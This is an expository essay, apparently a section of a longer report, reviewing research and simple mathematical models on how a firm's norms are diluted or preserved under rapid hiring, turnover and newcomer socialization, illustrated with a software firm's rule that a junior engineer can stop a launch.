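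In 1998, Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison reviewed 21 studies of the tenure distribution, 16 of which, Sørensen notes, had used the coefficient of variation. Carroll and Harrison proposed that differences in tenure matter when they accompany differences in culture, and tested how often they do with a computer simulation based on their 1991 model of hiring, socialization and departure. Spread in tenure usually accompanied spread in culture in the simulation, but how closely depended on the circumstances. For example, a one-year employee and a ten-year employee may hold much the same norms if their firm hires only people who already share its views, or brings newcomers round within weeks. Tenure is a better guide to employees' norms in a firm that does neither.

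Carroll and Harrison also showed that the standard result could arise without any conflict. In a team of ten, for example, eight people might be settled while the other two jobs are so unpleasant that whoever holds them quits every year. Those two jobs would produce both a turnover rate of 20 percent and a wide gap in the tenure distribution, so a researcher comparing this team with a calmer one would find that gaps and turnover go together. Arrivals and departures are also disruptive in themselves, as when a replacement has to learn the work, and the usual methods can't separate this disruption from friction between people who joined at different times. Carroll and Harrison suggested replacing the single measure with three, each tied to a different social process.

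Turnover can also cause gaps in tenure. Employees with short tenure are usually the most likely to leave, and the firm replaces them with new hires, so turnover in one year tends to widen the spread of tenure in the next.

Following people over time helps with this problem, and it has produced different findings. In *The Longitudinal Effects of Group Tenure Composition on Turnover* (2000), Sørensen used television managers' histories to separate the effects of their current teams from those of their earlier ones. The current mix of tenure generally made no difference to turnover, but managers who had been in mixed teams throughout their time at the station were more likely to leave. This suggests that people react to years of working across a tenure gap rather than to the gap at any one time. Harrison, Price and Bell likewise argue that time together changes how much overt differences matter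 compared with underlying ones.

This process has little time to work in a firm that doubles each year. Half the staff have been there for ten months or less, and the teams they joined may have changed several times since. If exits depend on accumulated experience, a survey of such a firm could find little effect of tenure gaps now and a much larger effect in three years.

Sørensen cites a 1998 review in which eight of nine published studies found a link between tenure spread and turnover, but the way most of the field measured spread makes this evidence less convincing. Later statistical reviews have mainly pooled studies of team performance rather than turnover. Across 39 studies and 8,757 teams, the direct effects of diversity on performance were very small, though two or three times larger after allowing for industry, occupation and kind of team. Those figures combine several kinds of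 diversity. Tenure gaps probably make some groups less cohesive, but the effect looks modest and depends heavily on setting.

### When the founders' model changes

Veterans may leave because the firm itself has changed, as well as because of the mix of people in it. Baron, Hannan and Burton examined this in *Labor Pains* (2001), using 327 yearly turnover figures from 101 young technology companies in Silicon Valley between 1991 and 1995. On average, a firm was about four and a half years old at the start of a yearly observation and lost 13 percent of its staff over the year.

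The researchers asked a founder of each firm what model of organization the founders had started with, and asked the current chief executive what model the firm followed now. They classified the answers on three points: what ties employees to the firm (affection, interesting work or money), how the firm coordinates and controls their work, and what it looks for when hiring. They measured change as the number of points, from zero to three, on which the two answers differed. At 44 percent of the firms, the answers matched on all three.

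Turnover was higher in firms where more had changed. Baron and colleagues give the difference between no change and change on all three points as 3.9 percentage points, but this seems to be a slip. They analyzed the square root of turnover and got 3.9 by squaring the increase alone. Adding the increase to their baseline before squaring gives a predicted turnover of about 7 percent in an unchanged firm and 21 percent in one that changed on all three points. Those figures don't account for other differences between firms. When Baron and colleagues controlled for the firm's age, size, industry and other characteristics, the effect of each change was up to a fifth smaller but still clear.

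New chief executives often brought in a new model. Firms that changed chief executive had higher turnover, but most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the change of model, so employees apparently objected more to the new terms than to the new chief executive.

Turnover also depended on which model a firm left and which it adopted. Some founders had wanted a family-like company that hired for cultural fit (the "commitment" model), and others had wanted to recruit elite talent and give it autonomy (the "star" model). Firms that replaced either model with a mixture that had no clear logic had significantly more turnover than stable firms. Turnover rose less when firms moved from the Valley's usual engineering culture, in which peers keep one another in line, to formal bureaucracy. The two largest increases, after a move from star to bureaucracy and after a move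 to close personal control by the boss, are each based on a single firm.

Baron and colleagues had no list of who left, so they inferred departures from each firm's tenure distribution. For each respect in which the model had changed, the share of staff with five or more years of service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was 5.1 points higher. These figures fit better with disenchanted long-serving staff leaving than with the other possibility they had considered, that recent hires would leave because they had joined on the strength of an outdated reputation.

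The researchers acknowledge that this inference is weaker than the link between change and turnover. Under the newcomer-share formula, a burst of hiring also lowers the proportion of long-serving staff, even if none of them leave. The analysis controlled for the firm's age and its size at two dates, but not for growth in the latest months, so a firm that changed its model because it was suddenly expanding would have shown much the same pattern.

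If the veterans did leave, the study suggests a feedback loop. When a firm changes its norms, some veterans dislike the result and leave, and newcomers replace them. As the share of newcomers rises, fewer people remember or defend the old norms, so further change meets less resistance.

In a firm that doubles in size, the loop adds little to the newcomer share. Raising attrition from 7 to 21 percent increases that share from about 54 to 61 percent. Suppose the firm is the software company, where 90 of the original 100 staff and 30 percent of newcomers accept the launch rule. Even if everyone who leaves supports the rule, the higher attrition lowers year-end support only from 58 to 53 percent, so most of the fall from the original 90 percent comes from hiring.

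A head count may understate the loss, however. The veterans who quit over a changed norm are likely to be those who cared about it most, and may have been the ones who spoke up in meetings. Their remaining colleagues also have less spare capacity to cope. Hausknecht, Trevor and Howard (2009), in *Unit-level voluntary turnover rates and customer service quality*, found that departures hurt customer service more in units with a high concentration of newcomers. Among the 54 firms with complete figures in the Silicon Valley data, those with higher turnover had slower revenue growth over the following two years.

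The first step of the loop is also uncertain, because Baron and colleagues could not date the changes of employment model. In some firms, high turnover may have come first and prompted the change. They doubt this was common, because their interviewees often described culture changes as divisive but never as a response to turnover. Leaders choose the employment model. The study shows what may happen after they change it, but offers no evidence that a large intake of newcomers would itself change the model.

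The loop can also stop. Each round of departures leaves fewer people who joined for the old model, and those hired under the new one have less reason to object to it. After a few years, the old norm could therefore be gone and turnover could settle down again.

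## How newcomers learn a firm's norms

A norm can outlast the people who started it if their successors learn it. At the software firm, the engineer who arrived in March would have to find out within a few months that a junior colleague's objection stops a launch. How the firm organizes those months may affect what the engineer learns. Van Maanen and Schein drafted the best-known theory on this subject in 1977.

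They distinguished three ways a newcomer might respond to a role. A custodial response takes over the role as it is. Content innovation keeps the role's purpose but changes how the work is done, and role innovation changes the purpose itself. Suppose the engineer's job is to review products before launch. A custodial reviewer raises concerns at the launch meeting, as earlier reviewers did. A content innovator might replace the meeting with automated tests, but would still hold back a product that failed them. A role innovator might decide that a reviewer is there to help products ship on time.

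A reviewer who mainly wants products to ship is the most obvious threat to the launch rule. Replacing launch meetings with another method can also weaken the rule, because newcomers no longer see a junior colleague stop a launch.

### Six choices about entry

The theory's six pairs of tactics are choices that an organization makes whenever somebody joins, whether or not a manager has thought about them.

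| Tactics | What differs | Example at the software firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collective or individual | Whether newcomers go through entry together or singly | Thirty engineers start on the same Monday and take a two-week course, or each joins a team alone |
| Formal or informal | Whether newcomers learn apart from regular staff | Recruits practice on a training copy of the product, or fix real bugs beside colleagues from the first day |
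| Sequential or random | Whether known steps lead to the full role | An engineer fixes bugs, then builds a feature, then runs a launch, or takes whatever work turns up |
| Fixed or variable | Whether newcomers know the timetable | Everyone may run a launch after six months, or whenever a manager thinks they are ready |
| Serial or disjunctive | Whether someone experienced in the role teaches it | The outgoing launch reviewer trains a successor, or the new reviewer has no predecessor to ask |
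| Investiture or divestiture | Whether the firm affirms the newcomer's existing identity or tries to change it | A manager asks a new hire to bring methods from an earlier job, or to forget them |

An organization can switch tactics partway through training newcomers. Union City's police recruits had collective, formal training at the academy, then individual, informal and serial training when each went out with an experienced patrolman. The academy's harsh discipline looks like divestiture.

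Van Maanen and Schein expected some tactics to preserve a role and others to change it. The next table lists the combinations they thought most likely to produce each response. A dash means that their prediction included neither tactic in that pair.

| Pair | Custodial response | Content innovation | Role innovation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective or individual | – | Collective | Individual |
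| Formal or informal | – | Formal | Informal |
| Sequential or random | Sequential | Random | Random |
| Fixed or variable | Variable | Fixed | – |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial | Disjunctive | Disjunctive |
| Investiture or divestiture | Divestiture | – | Investiture |

Serial entry preserves a role because the newcomer has someone to copy. Sequential entry has a similar effect because people who have already taken each step can explain it, and a newcomer has to do as they did to advance. Variable timetables are in the custodial column on the reasoning that newcomers who don't know when they will be promoted depend heavily on the manager who decides, and so avoid risks.

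Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, used anxiety to connect these predictions. Newcomers who know exactly what to do feel little anxiety and carry on as their predecessors did. Very anxious newcomers either conform or rebel, and they produce little that is new either way. Innovation is most likely when anxiety is moderate. Epstein took this idea from earlier research on scientists and engineers, who did creative work when they had some uncertainty and a good deal of security.

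Epstein did not separate the two kinds of innovation, and classed collective and formal entry as custodial. This fits the table if recruits trained in a class accept the purpose of a role and change only its methods. In Epstein's account, individual and informal entry could go either way, depending on who does the teaching. An engineer who joins a team alone will learn a different idea of the job from a reviewer who loves stopping launches than from one who has never stopped a launch.

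### Recruits who learn from one another

Mass hiring pushes a firm to introduce newcomers in groups. A firm of 1,000 that doubles in a year, with 10 percent attrition, hires about 1,150 people, or 22 a week. Running one class every Monday is much easier than arranging 22 separate introductions each week.

Newcomers in the same class face the same problems and compare answers, so they come to share a view of the job, which may differ from the firm's. Suppose a recruit mentions at lunch that at a previous employer only directors could delay a launch. Several others say the same of their old firms, and no veteran is there to explain that this firm is different. When the class disperses two weeks later, each recruit joins a team assuming that the rule applies here too, and has a couple of dozen friends who assume the same. An engineer who joined alone might have made the same assumption, but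 would have had nobody to back it up when colleagues behaved differently.

Epstein noted that recruits may resist a norm more when they are separated from existing staff, so combining formal and collective entry is riskier for the norm than collective entry alone.

On the other hand, a class uses a veteran's time efficiently. One person who has seen a junior colleague stop a launch can describe it to 30 recruits in an hour. The recruits all hear the same account, and each knows that the others heard it too.

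### When veterans run short

Serial entry needs a veteran for each newcomer to learn from. At the end of a year, the number of newcomers per veteran is:

newcomers per veteran = (g + a)/(1 − a)

where g is growth and a is attrition, as before. With 10 percent attrition, the ratio is 0.4 in a firm that grows by 25 percent, 1.2 in one that doubles and 2.3 in one that triples. A newcomer share of 55 percent therefore leaves each veteran with slightly more than one person to teach.

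However, the newcomers do not all need teaching at once. If it takes three months to learn the norms, then under the steady-growth assumptions used earlier, 18 percent of the doubling firm's staff are still learning them at any given time, and 45 percent have been there at least a year. That is two learners for every five veterans, which seems manageable.

Three months may be too optimistic for technical work. Capitano and colleagues (2022) asked experts on 35 occupations how long newcomers take to adjust, and the estimates were longer for more complex jobs. Jobs with unstructured work and a lot of autonomy, which include many research and engineering jobs, also took longer to understand. The doubling firm has about 0.7 learners per veteran if learning takes six months, and the ratio is back to 1.2 if it takes a year.

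Even with three months of learning, the firm has to deliberately assign veterans to teach new hires. If it pairs each new hire with a random colleague who is past the first three months, 45 percent of those teachers will have been there for less than a year. Some of them will have learned the launch rule from another newcomer, or not at all.

The average also doesn't show which teams have too few veterans for serial entry. In the earlier example of uneven growth, the research team had 120 newcomers and 360 veterans, so every newcomer could have learned from three veterans. The sales team had 410 newcomers and 90 veterans, or more than four newcomers per veteran, so entry into that team was largely disjunctive, even if the firm's official onboarding process was serial.

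Epstein's study suggests that a shortage can appear at much lower rates of growth. Epstein interviewed 13 supervisors at LINC, a pseudonym for the main engineering group in a computer company that had grown by more than 20 percent a year between 1976 and 1982. All 12 who discussed the working environment described it as unstructured, with newcomers left to succeed or fail on their own. Ten said that people learned about job levels and career options informally, "by osmosis" or by asking. One described a newcomer who arrived on his first day to find that the person who had hired him had left.

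Epstein concluded that LINC had too few role models and that many of the people introducing newcomers were probably recent arrivals themselves. Yet if headcount grew by 20 percent and nobody left, newcomers made up only 17 percent of the staff. That estimate is shaky, because the growth figure is for the whole company and may refer to sales. The shortage of role models is also debatable. Epstein inferred it mostly from LINC's rapid growth and unclear career paths, and supervisors described giving some newcomers an official mentor for technical work. LINC's newcomers may still have had nobody to teach them how to get on in the organization.

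A new engineer may have a mentor who explains the code but never mentions launches. In *Three Competing Models of Communication During Organizational Socialization*, Hart (2000) argued that research on socialization tactics had neglected the content of the messages that come with a tactic, as well as informal tactics that the organization may not have approved.

Serial entry also preserves only what the veteran believes and does. In *Socialization of Police Violence*, Rizer (2025) studied field training officers in three American police departments and described these officers, like those who trained Union City's recruits, as key transmitters of norms, values and behavior. If a field training officer thinks the academy's rules are naive, a recruit who copies that officer will learn a norm the department never wanted. A software firm that pairs every new engineer with a veteran who finds the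 launch rule tiresome will have the same problem.

### Testing the tactics

Epstein also used LINC to test the theory, by working out which tactics an innovative organization should use and comparing them with what the supervisors described. The comparison covered the six pairs above and a seventh, on whether one failure rules out later promotion. LINC matched the theory on six of the seven pairs.

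This support is weaker than it seems. Epstein did not measure how innovative the newcomers were, and relied on LINC's reputation and an internal document to class the company as innovative. The theory also allows a cautious organization to use individual and informal entry, so LINC's use of them proves little. LINC may also have chosen people who already fitted in, which could explain how its newcomers behaved. One supervisor thought many recruits were "already ... part of the culture" when they came.

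LINC had no timetable for promotions, which should have made people anxious and conformist. But one supervisor said career planning probably didn't matter because the company was growing so fast that it needed people at every level. People worry less about when they will be promoted if promotions are plentiful, so variable timetables may not protect existing norms in a fast-growing firm.

Gareth Jones (1986) tested the theory more systematically and revised it. Jones grouped collective, formal, sequential, fixed, serial and investiture tactics as "institutionalized" entry, and their opposites as "individualized" entry. This contradicts the 1979 predictions on two pairs of tactics. Van Maanen and Schein had associated fixed timetables and investiture with innovation, but Jones expected both to make newcomers more custodial, because a person who feels welcome and knows what will happen next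 has less reason to change anything.

Jones surveyed 102 MBA graduates before they started new jobs and again about five months in. Those who described their entry as institutionalized tended to take a custodial approach to their role, while those with individualized entry were more innovative. The link was stronger among graduates who started with less confidence in their abilities. A survey of 160 newly hired information-systems staff in five cities also linked institutionalized tactics to a custodial approach.

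In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates with institutionalized entry made fewer attempts to change their roles and fewer actual changes. They also reported less stress, clearer expectations, more commitment to the organization and less intention to quit. Those with individualized entry rated their own performance higher. A firm that wants newcomers to improve its methods may therefore have to accept some confusion and a greater risk of losing them.

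These results are hard to apply to a firm that doubles every year, because mass hiring fits only part of the institutionalized package. It makes entry more collective and often more formal, but also more disjunctive. A scale that averages the six pairs might give such a firm a middling score that doesn't match any newcomer's experience. The original theory is more useful here because it associates the combination of collective, formal and disjunctive entry with content innovation. It implies that newcomers at a fast-growing firm should keep the purpose of a role and change how they carry it out. None of these studies tested that prediction in a firm where newcomers were a majority.

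Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that some of the tactics firms use to socialize newcomers have stronger effects than others. Bauer, Bodner and colleagues (2007) combined 70 samples in *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*. They proposed that these tactics and newcomers' own search for information help newcomers adjust, and that adjustment in turn affects satisfaction, commitment, performance and turnover. They measured adjustment by how clearly newcomers understood their role, how confident they were in doing it, and how well colleagues accepted them. The data generally supported their model.

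A recent and much larger meta-analysis of 183 samples separates three kinds of tactics and adds a fourth measure of adjustment, newcomers' sense that they fit the organization. In the correlations below, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What newcomers reported | Correlation with measures of adjustment |
| --- | --- |
| Serial and investiture tactics | 0.29 to 0.47 |
| Sequential and fixed tactics | 0.23 to 0.43 |
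| Collective and formal tactics | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Mentoring and support from colleagues | 0.22 to 0.38 |

A firm that responds to growth by running more classes while its veterans become scarce therefore strengthens the tactics most weakly linked to adjustment and loses some of the most strongly linked ones. The few studies of colleagues who undermine newcomers found even larger correlations, between −0.39 and −0.50. An overworked or resentful veteran may be worse for a newcomer than no veteran.

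Previous work experience made no difference to newcomers' adjustment after the researchers allowed for other factors. Experienced people learned the job, gained confidence and won acceptance about as well as others did. But an engineer can do all of that and still think that only directors should stop a launch, so the finding doesn't answer the objection that experienced engineers are harder to socialize than 24-year-old police recruits.

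Most of this evidence comes from correlations between newcomers' own answers. For example, Jones's widely used questionnaire includes an item on whether other newcomers have helped the respondent understand the job, and someone who is settling in well may be more inclined to say yes. Studies also typically survey one newcomer per organization, so researchers can't tell whether a favorable answer reflects a well-organized employer or a contented employee.

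Experiments avoid this problem by assigning newcomers to different kinds of orientation. Daniel Cable, Francesca Gino and Bradley Staats (2013) did so at Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company. One group of new employees had an orientation that emphasized their own strengths and how to use them at work, a second had one that emphasized pride in Wipro, and a third had the company's usual training, which concentrated on skills. After six months, the first group had more satisfied customers and were more likely to have stayed.

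The orientation about personal strengths was a form of investiture, so the experiment suggests that investiture helps a firm keep its recruits. It doesn't settle whether Jones or the original theory was right about investiture and innovation, because retention and customer satisfaction don't measure whether people changed their roles. The result also calls for caution because Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which Gino denies, and revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. The Wipro paper was not one of the four, but it would be good for other researchers to repeat the experiment.

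### Measuring adjustment through email

Sameer Srivastava, Amir Goldberg and colleagues (2018) found a way to follow newcomers without asking them anything. They analyzed 10.2 million internal emails from a mid-sized technology firm. For each employee, they sorted the words in sent and received messages into categories, such as negations, swearing and expressions of emotion, and compared the two sets month by month. Their measure of cultural fit is:

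fit = −log[½D(s‖m) + ½D(r‖m)]

Here s is the share of each word category in the emails a person sent, r is the share in those the person received, and m is the average of the two. D(s‖m) is the sum of s log(s/m) over the categories and measures how far the sent emails differ from that average. Fit is high when people write to their colleagues in a similar way to how their colleagues write to them.

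Newcomers who adapted quickly were less likely to be fired, but no less likely to quit. Among people who had adapted well, a later fall in fit was a warning sign of quitting. A questionnaire given in the first few months would miss this, because these people would still appear successfully socialized.

One drawback of the method for studying norms is that style is only a rough guide to conduct. An engineer might pick up colleagues' jokes and abbreviations within weeks but still stay silent when a launch looks unsafe.

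The formula also gives the same result if s and r are swapped, so it doesn't show who adapted to whom. At the software firm, the gap would close equally whether the newcomers accepted the launch rule or the veterans gave it up. A measure of similarity alone would count both cases as successful adjustment.

The problem gets worse as the newcomer share rises, because more of a newcomer's incoming email comes from other newcomers. It also makes the finding about people who quit harder to interpret. A fall in fit may mean that an employee has started to withdraw, or that the employee writes as before while a wave of hiring has changed how everyone else writes. The second explanation would match the Silicon Valley data, where long-serving staff seemed to leave after their firms changed.

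### Whether the norm itself moved

Separating these possibilities requires data on veterans as well as newcomers, ideally from before the intake and about a year after it. Few socialization studies have such data. The outcomes in the larger meta-analysis all describe the newcomer: satisfaction, commitment, intention to quit, actual turnover, performance and well-being. The studies also began, on average, almost three months after newcomers started the job, and followed them for about six more. A class of recruits could already have settled on its own view of the rules before the first measurement.

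Turnover was only weakly linked to adjustment. The correlation between acceptance by colleagues and actually leaving was −0.12, so acceptance accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in who left. The correlation was slightly stronger for newcomers' sense of fit, at −0.16.

Some researchers have begun to study the veterans. Jackson, Stone and Alvarez's *Socialization Amidst Diversity* proposed a framework for how a team's make-up affects both its established members and its newcomers. Liu and colleagues (2023) examined how experienced team members react to newcomers and how those reactions affect the team. Rizer's fieldwork also concentrates on the trainers. This work doesn't test whether a firm's norms survive a large intake, but it does treat veterans as people who may teach well, teach badly or change their own minds.

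Remote work may make norms harder both to learn and to measure. Many norms show up in small reactions, such as the silence after a manager dismisses a concern, and new employees who work from home see fewer of these reactions. Woo, Endacott and Myers (2023) found that remote newcomers made up for this by arranging online small talk and searching through digital records. The newcomers also tested limits unintentionally, presumably because they did not know what the limits were until someone objected.

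There are too few such studies to pool, so it is unclear whether remote newcomers learn norms more slowly or just differently. Digital records might help in some cases. A veteran who has left is no longer there to tell newcomers about a stopped launch, but if the argument took place in a chat channel, an engineer who joins two years later can read the junior colleague's objection and the head of product's reply.

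## Models of culture under growth and turnover

Most socialization studies follow a single intake of newcomers for less than a year. But in a firm that keeps doubling, each year's newcomers teach the next year's what they have learned. If each intake learns most of a norm but not all of it, the losses accumulate. Researchers have used mathematical models and computer simulations to study how this happens and what can prevent it.

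### How a norm dilutes

A small model with invented numbers shows the basic problem. Everyone has a score between 0 and 1 for how fully they adhere to a norm, and the firm's average at the start of the year is c. Newcomers arrive with an average of h, make up a share n of the staff by the end of the year, and close a fraction s of the gap between themselves and their colleagues. Veterans keep their scores. The average at the end of the year is then:

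new c = (1 − n)c + n[h + s(c − h)]

Subtracting h from both sides simplifies this to:

new c − h = [1 − n(1 − s)] × (c − h)

Suppose the software firm's staff average 0.9 on the launch rule, newcomers arrive at 0.4 and make up 55 percent of the staff, and they close 60 percent of the gap in a year. The multiplier in square brackets is 0.78, so average adherence falls to 0.79 after one year and 0.70 after two. It keeps falling toward the newcomers' starting level of 0.4, and the remaining distance halves every 2.8 years.

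No intake in this example learns badly. The first rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in a year, but its members then join the average that the next intake learns from and bring it down to 0.79, so the second intake reaches only 0.63.

Now suppose that everyone, after learning from colleagues, also closes a fraction k of the remaining gap to a fixed standard of 0.9. The standard might come from founders who never change their minds about the rule, or from a written version that managers enforce. Adherence then settles at:

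c = h + k(0.9 − h)/[1 − (1 − k)(1 − n(1 − s))]

This comes to about 0.67 if k is 0.2 and 0.81 if k is 0.5. The table compares these cases with others, all starting from 0.9. Each uses the numbers from the original example, apart from any change given in the first column.

| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
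| Newcomers close 80 percent of the gap | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Newcomers are 10 percent of staff | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Recruits arrive at 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Fixed standard, k = 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Fixed standard, k = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Recruits arrive at 0.7 and k = 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Better teaching by peers slows the drift but doesn't stop it, unless newcomers close the entire gap. Slower hiring also only delays the drift, although the delay can be long. With 10 percent newcomers, the firm takes 17 years to drift halfway. Stopping the drift requires either a standard that doesn't move with the average or recruits who already hold the norm. The two can partly replace each other. A firm whose recruits arrive at 0.7 needs only k = 0.2, while one whose recruits arrive at 0.4 needs k = 0.5 to end up in the same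 place.

The assumption that veterans keep their scores is optimistic. If newcomers pull veterans down by as much in total as veterans pull newcomers up, contact between them leaves the average unchanged, so only hiring changes it. Adherence in the original example then falls to 0.63 in the first year and 0.50 in the second.

A standard is also harder to keep fixed than the formula implies. It will drift too if the people who uphold it leave, or if the firm fills its management posts with outsiders who have their own ideas about launches.

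### Harrison and Carroll's model

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, whose simulation of tenure gaps is described above, built a fuller model in their 1991 article "Keeping the faith". Each simulated employee has a score for how far they have absorbed the organization's culture, and the simulation advances in steps. In *組織文化の組織内浸透に影響を与える要因*, a study of what helps or hinders the spread of a culture, 髙橋 (Takahashi, 2021) describes the model as a set of three functions.

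The first function covers hiring. The entry rate, the growth rate and the turnover rate determine how many people join at each step. More selective hiring raises the average initial score of recruits and makes them more alike.

The second covers socialization, which changes the score of everybody already inside. In outline, the update rule is:

new score = old score + effect of managers + effect of coworkers − decay

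Managers raise scores through, for example, training. The effect of coworkers depends on the average score in the organization. Decay represents the tendency of a culture to fade when nobody reinforces it.

The third function gives each person's probability of leaving. One part is the same for everyone and covers reasons such as a better job offer. The other part is higher for people with low scores, who may quit because they dislike the culture or be fired because they don't fit in.

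Most of these settings have a counterpart in the small model. Selectivity corresponds to h, coworkers to s and managers to k, while growth and turnover together produce n. The main addition is that a person's score affects their chance of leaving. Suppose 90 of a firm's 100 employees fully accept the launch rule and ten reject it. If ten people leave at random, support among those who remain stays around 90 percent. If the ten who reject the rule leave, support rises to 100 percent, even though no one who stayed has changed their view.

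According to Takahashi's summary of the 1991 results, selective hiring and strong socialization by managers both raised the average score, as one would expect. It is more surprising that turnover made almost no difference and that organizations that grew faster settled at a high level of culture.

The turnover result makes sense if the model's two kinds of departure offset each other. Random departures remove people the organization has already socialized, while departures of misfits remove people who were lowering the average. Selective hiring then limits the damage from replacing either group.

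The growth result is harder to reconcile with dilution. In the small model, faster growth can raise adherence only if recruits arrive with higher scores than the existing staff, as they might in a firm that has recently become more selective. Growth does make adherence settle sooner, but it can settle at a lower level, so a stable culture isn't necessarily a strong one. With a fixed standard and k = 0.2, the doubling firm covers half the distance to its final level of 0.67 in a year and a half, while a firm with 10 percent newcomers takes more than two and a half years to cover half the distance to 0.83.

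In later simulations using the same framework, however, growth slowed the integration of two merged firms' cultures, and shrinkage sped it up. A merger is a special case because the firm begins with two cultures and every new recruit belongs to neither. But a lab that buys startups while hiring thousands of people resembles a merged firm more than a settled one. The 1991 finding is therefore weak evidence that a norm will survive rapid growth.

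### What the 2006 book added

*Culture and Demography in Organizations* (Harrison and Carroll, 2006) applied the model to a much wider set of problems, including decline, top management teams, terrorist networks, mergers, and organizational aging and failure. According to the publisher's description, demographic processes were central throughout and led to some surprising insights that studying socialization alone would have missed.

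The book also compares stylized types of organization. A modeler can represent each type as a combination of settings. A police force like Union City's might combine slow growth and low turnover with strong socialization by both managers and colleagues. An AI lab might have very fast growth, selective hiring and too few long-serving colleagues to do much socializing. Comparing types is useful because certain settings tend to occur together, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another, but it makes it harder to tell which setting causes a difference between two types.

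In the merger simulations, the strongest influences were selective hiring, socialization by managers, and what Harrison and Carroll call alienation, the degree to which people who don't fit in leave voluntarily. LaPlante (2006), writing about the book for Stanford's business school, explains that a firm might increase alienation by having managers or peers ignore such an employee or hand out unpleasant assignments until the person quits. Carroll told LaPlante that firms should treat the finding about alienation with caution because it rests on the assumptions of a theoretical model, and that other methods might be more attractive.

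The model also calls for caution because it treats all cultures alike, whatever their norms. Driving out misfits might strengthen a norm of punctuality but could weaken the launch rule, which depends on junior people believing that they can object without being punished. Colleagues who saw a dissenter shunned over some other matter would probably keep their next concern to themselves. The average score could rise as misfits left, even as fewer people raised objections.

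The model also doesn't predict which employees will be misfits. If executives change what they want, the veterans may have the low scores. This fits Baron and colleagues' study of Silicon Valley firms, in which long-serving staff seemed to leave after the employment model changed. In the simulation, their departure would count as a gain for the culture, because the score measures closeness to whatever management now prefers.

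### Individual contacts instead of averages

Takahashi objected that Harrison and Carroll applied coworkers' influence uniformly, through the average score, although people learn a culture from the few colleagues they meet. Takahashi also thought the model should link growth to selectivity, since a firm that needs many people quickly is likely to lower its standards.

Takahashi therefore rebuilt the model with individual people who move around at random and influence those they run into. Recruiters meet applicants in a simulated labor market, and employees meet one another inside the firm. Everyone has a fixed level of conformity, S, between 0 and 1. When an employee with score C meets a colleague with a higher score, C′, the rule is:

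new C = C + S(C′ − C)

When an employee with a score of 0.4 and a conformity of 0.5 meets a colleague with a score of 0.8, the employee's score rises to 0.6 and the colleague's stays the same. If an employee goes several steps without meeting anyone with a higher score, the employee's score decays. Managers also raise everyone's score a little at each step, and they have the most effect on people who conform easily and whose scores have the most room to rise.

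The probability that the firm hires an applicant with score C is:

C + (1 − C) × G/(1 − T)

where G is the growth rate and T the turnover rate. With no growth, an applicant at 0.4 has a 40 percent chance of getting the job. If growth is 50 percent and turnover is 10 percent, the chance is 73 percent, and if growth is 100 percent the firm takes everybody.

For anyone short of retirement age, the probability of leaving at each step is:

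(1 − C)³ × A + E

A sets how strongly a poor fit drives people out, and E covers other reasons for leaving. Because of the cube, the first term is 216 times as large for someone at 0.4 as for someone at 0.9, so the departures it accounts for are almost entirely of people who have absorbed little of the culture.

Takahashi ran each version 30 times and compared average scores after 100 steps. The next table gives the approximate changes, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

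| What increased | From low to medium | From medium to high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Socialization by managers | +2 | +7 |
| Growth | −2 | −2 |
| Turnover | +3.5 | +2 |

More selective hiring also raised scores. Growth now weakened the culture, but Takahashi admits that this follows more or less directly from the assumption that fast-growing firms are less selective. The simulation mainly confirms that the other processes don't cancel the effect.

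The result for managers is more informative because it wasn't built into the model. Modest effort made little difference because decay undid most of the gains. Above a certain level of effort, enough employees had high scores that people kept meeting colleagues who could raise their own, and each further increase in managers' effort had a larger effect. If real firms work like this, a lab that responds to a wave of hiring with slightly more training may see almost no benefit and wrongly conclude that training is useless.

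Turnover strengthened the culture because people with low scores left and applicants whom recruiters had already influenced took their places. This result depends on the cube in the exit formula and on recruiters having time to get to know applicants, but even more on the assumption that contact can only raise scores. Takahashi justified that assumption by arguing that meeting a less committed colleague might either discourage an employee or spur them on. That may be reasonable when one new engineer joins a team of veterans. When a veteran sits in a meeting with five newcomers who all think the launch should go ahead, the veteran seems much more likely to give way.

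### Why full conformity has a cost

In all these simulations, a higher score counts as success, even if the culture is wrong about something. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, asked how well an organization learns the truth when it both teaches its members and learns from them.

March's simulated organization faces 30 yes-or-no questions about the world, each with a right answer, coded as 1 or −1. One question might be whether automated tests catch most serious faults. Each of the 50 members has a belief about each question, coded as 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion, and these beliefs start out random. The organization also has beliefs, which March calls its code. They represent the received wisdom in its procedures and norms, and they all start at 0.

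In each period, a member who disagrees with the code on a question adopts the code's answer with probability p₁, the speed of socialization. If the code has no answer, the member's belief stays as it is. Meanwhile the code learns from the members who are right on more questions than it is. If most of this better-informed group disagrees with the code on a question, the chance that the code nevertheless stays the same is:

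(1 − p₂)ᵏ

where p₂ is the speed at which the code learns, and k is now the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If six disagree, two agree and p₂ is 0.5, the chance of no change is about 6 percent.

Neither the members nor the organization can check an answer against the world. Knowledge improves only because the code copies better-informed people, including their mistakes, and everyone else copies the code. Gradually, the beliefs of all 50 people come to match the code completely. They then stop changing, even if some are wrong.

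March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. Slower socialization left the organization with more correct answers in the end, especially if the code learned fast. For example, an engineer might be right about the automated tests when the code is wrong. If p₁ is 0.9, the engineer has a 10 percent chance of still holding the correct belief after one period and a 1 percent chance after two. If p₁ is 0.1, the chance is 59 percent after five periods, which gives the code much longer to learn from the engineer.

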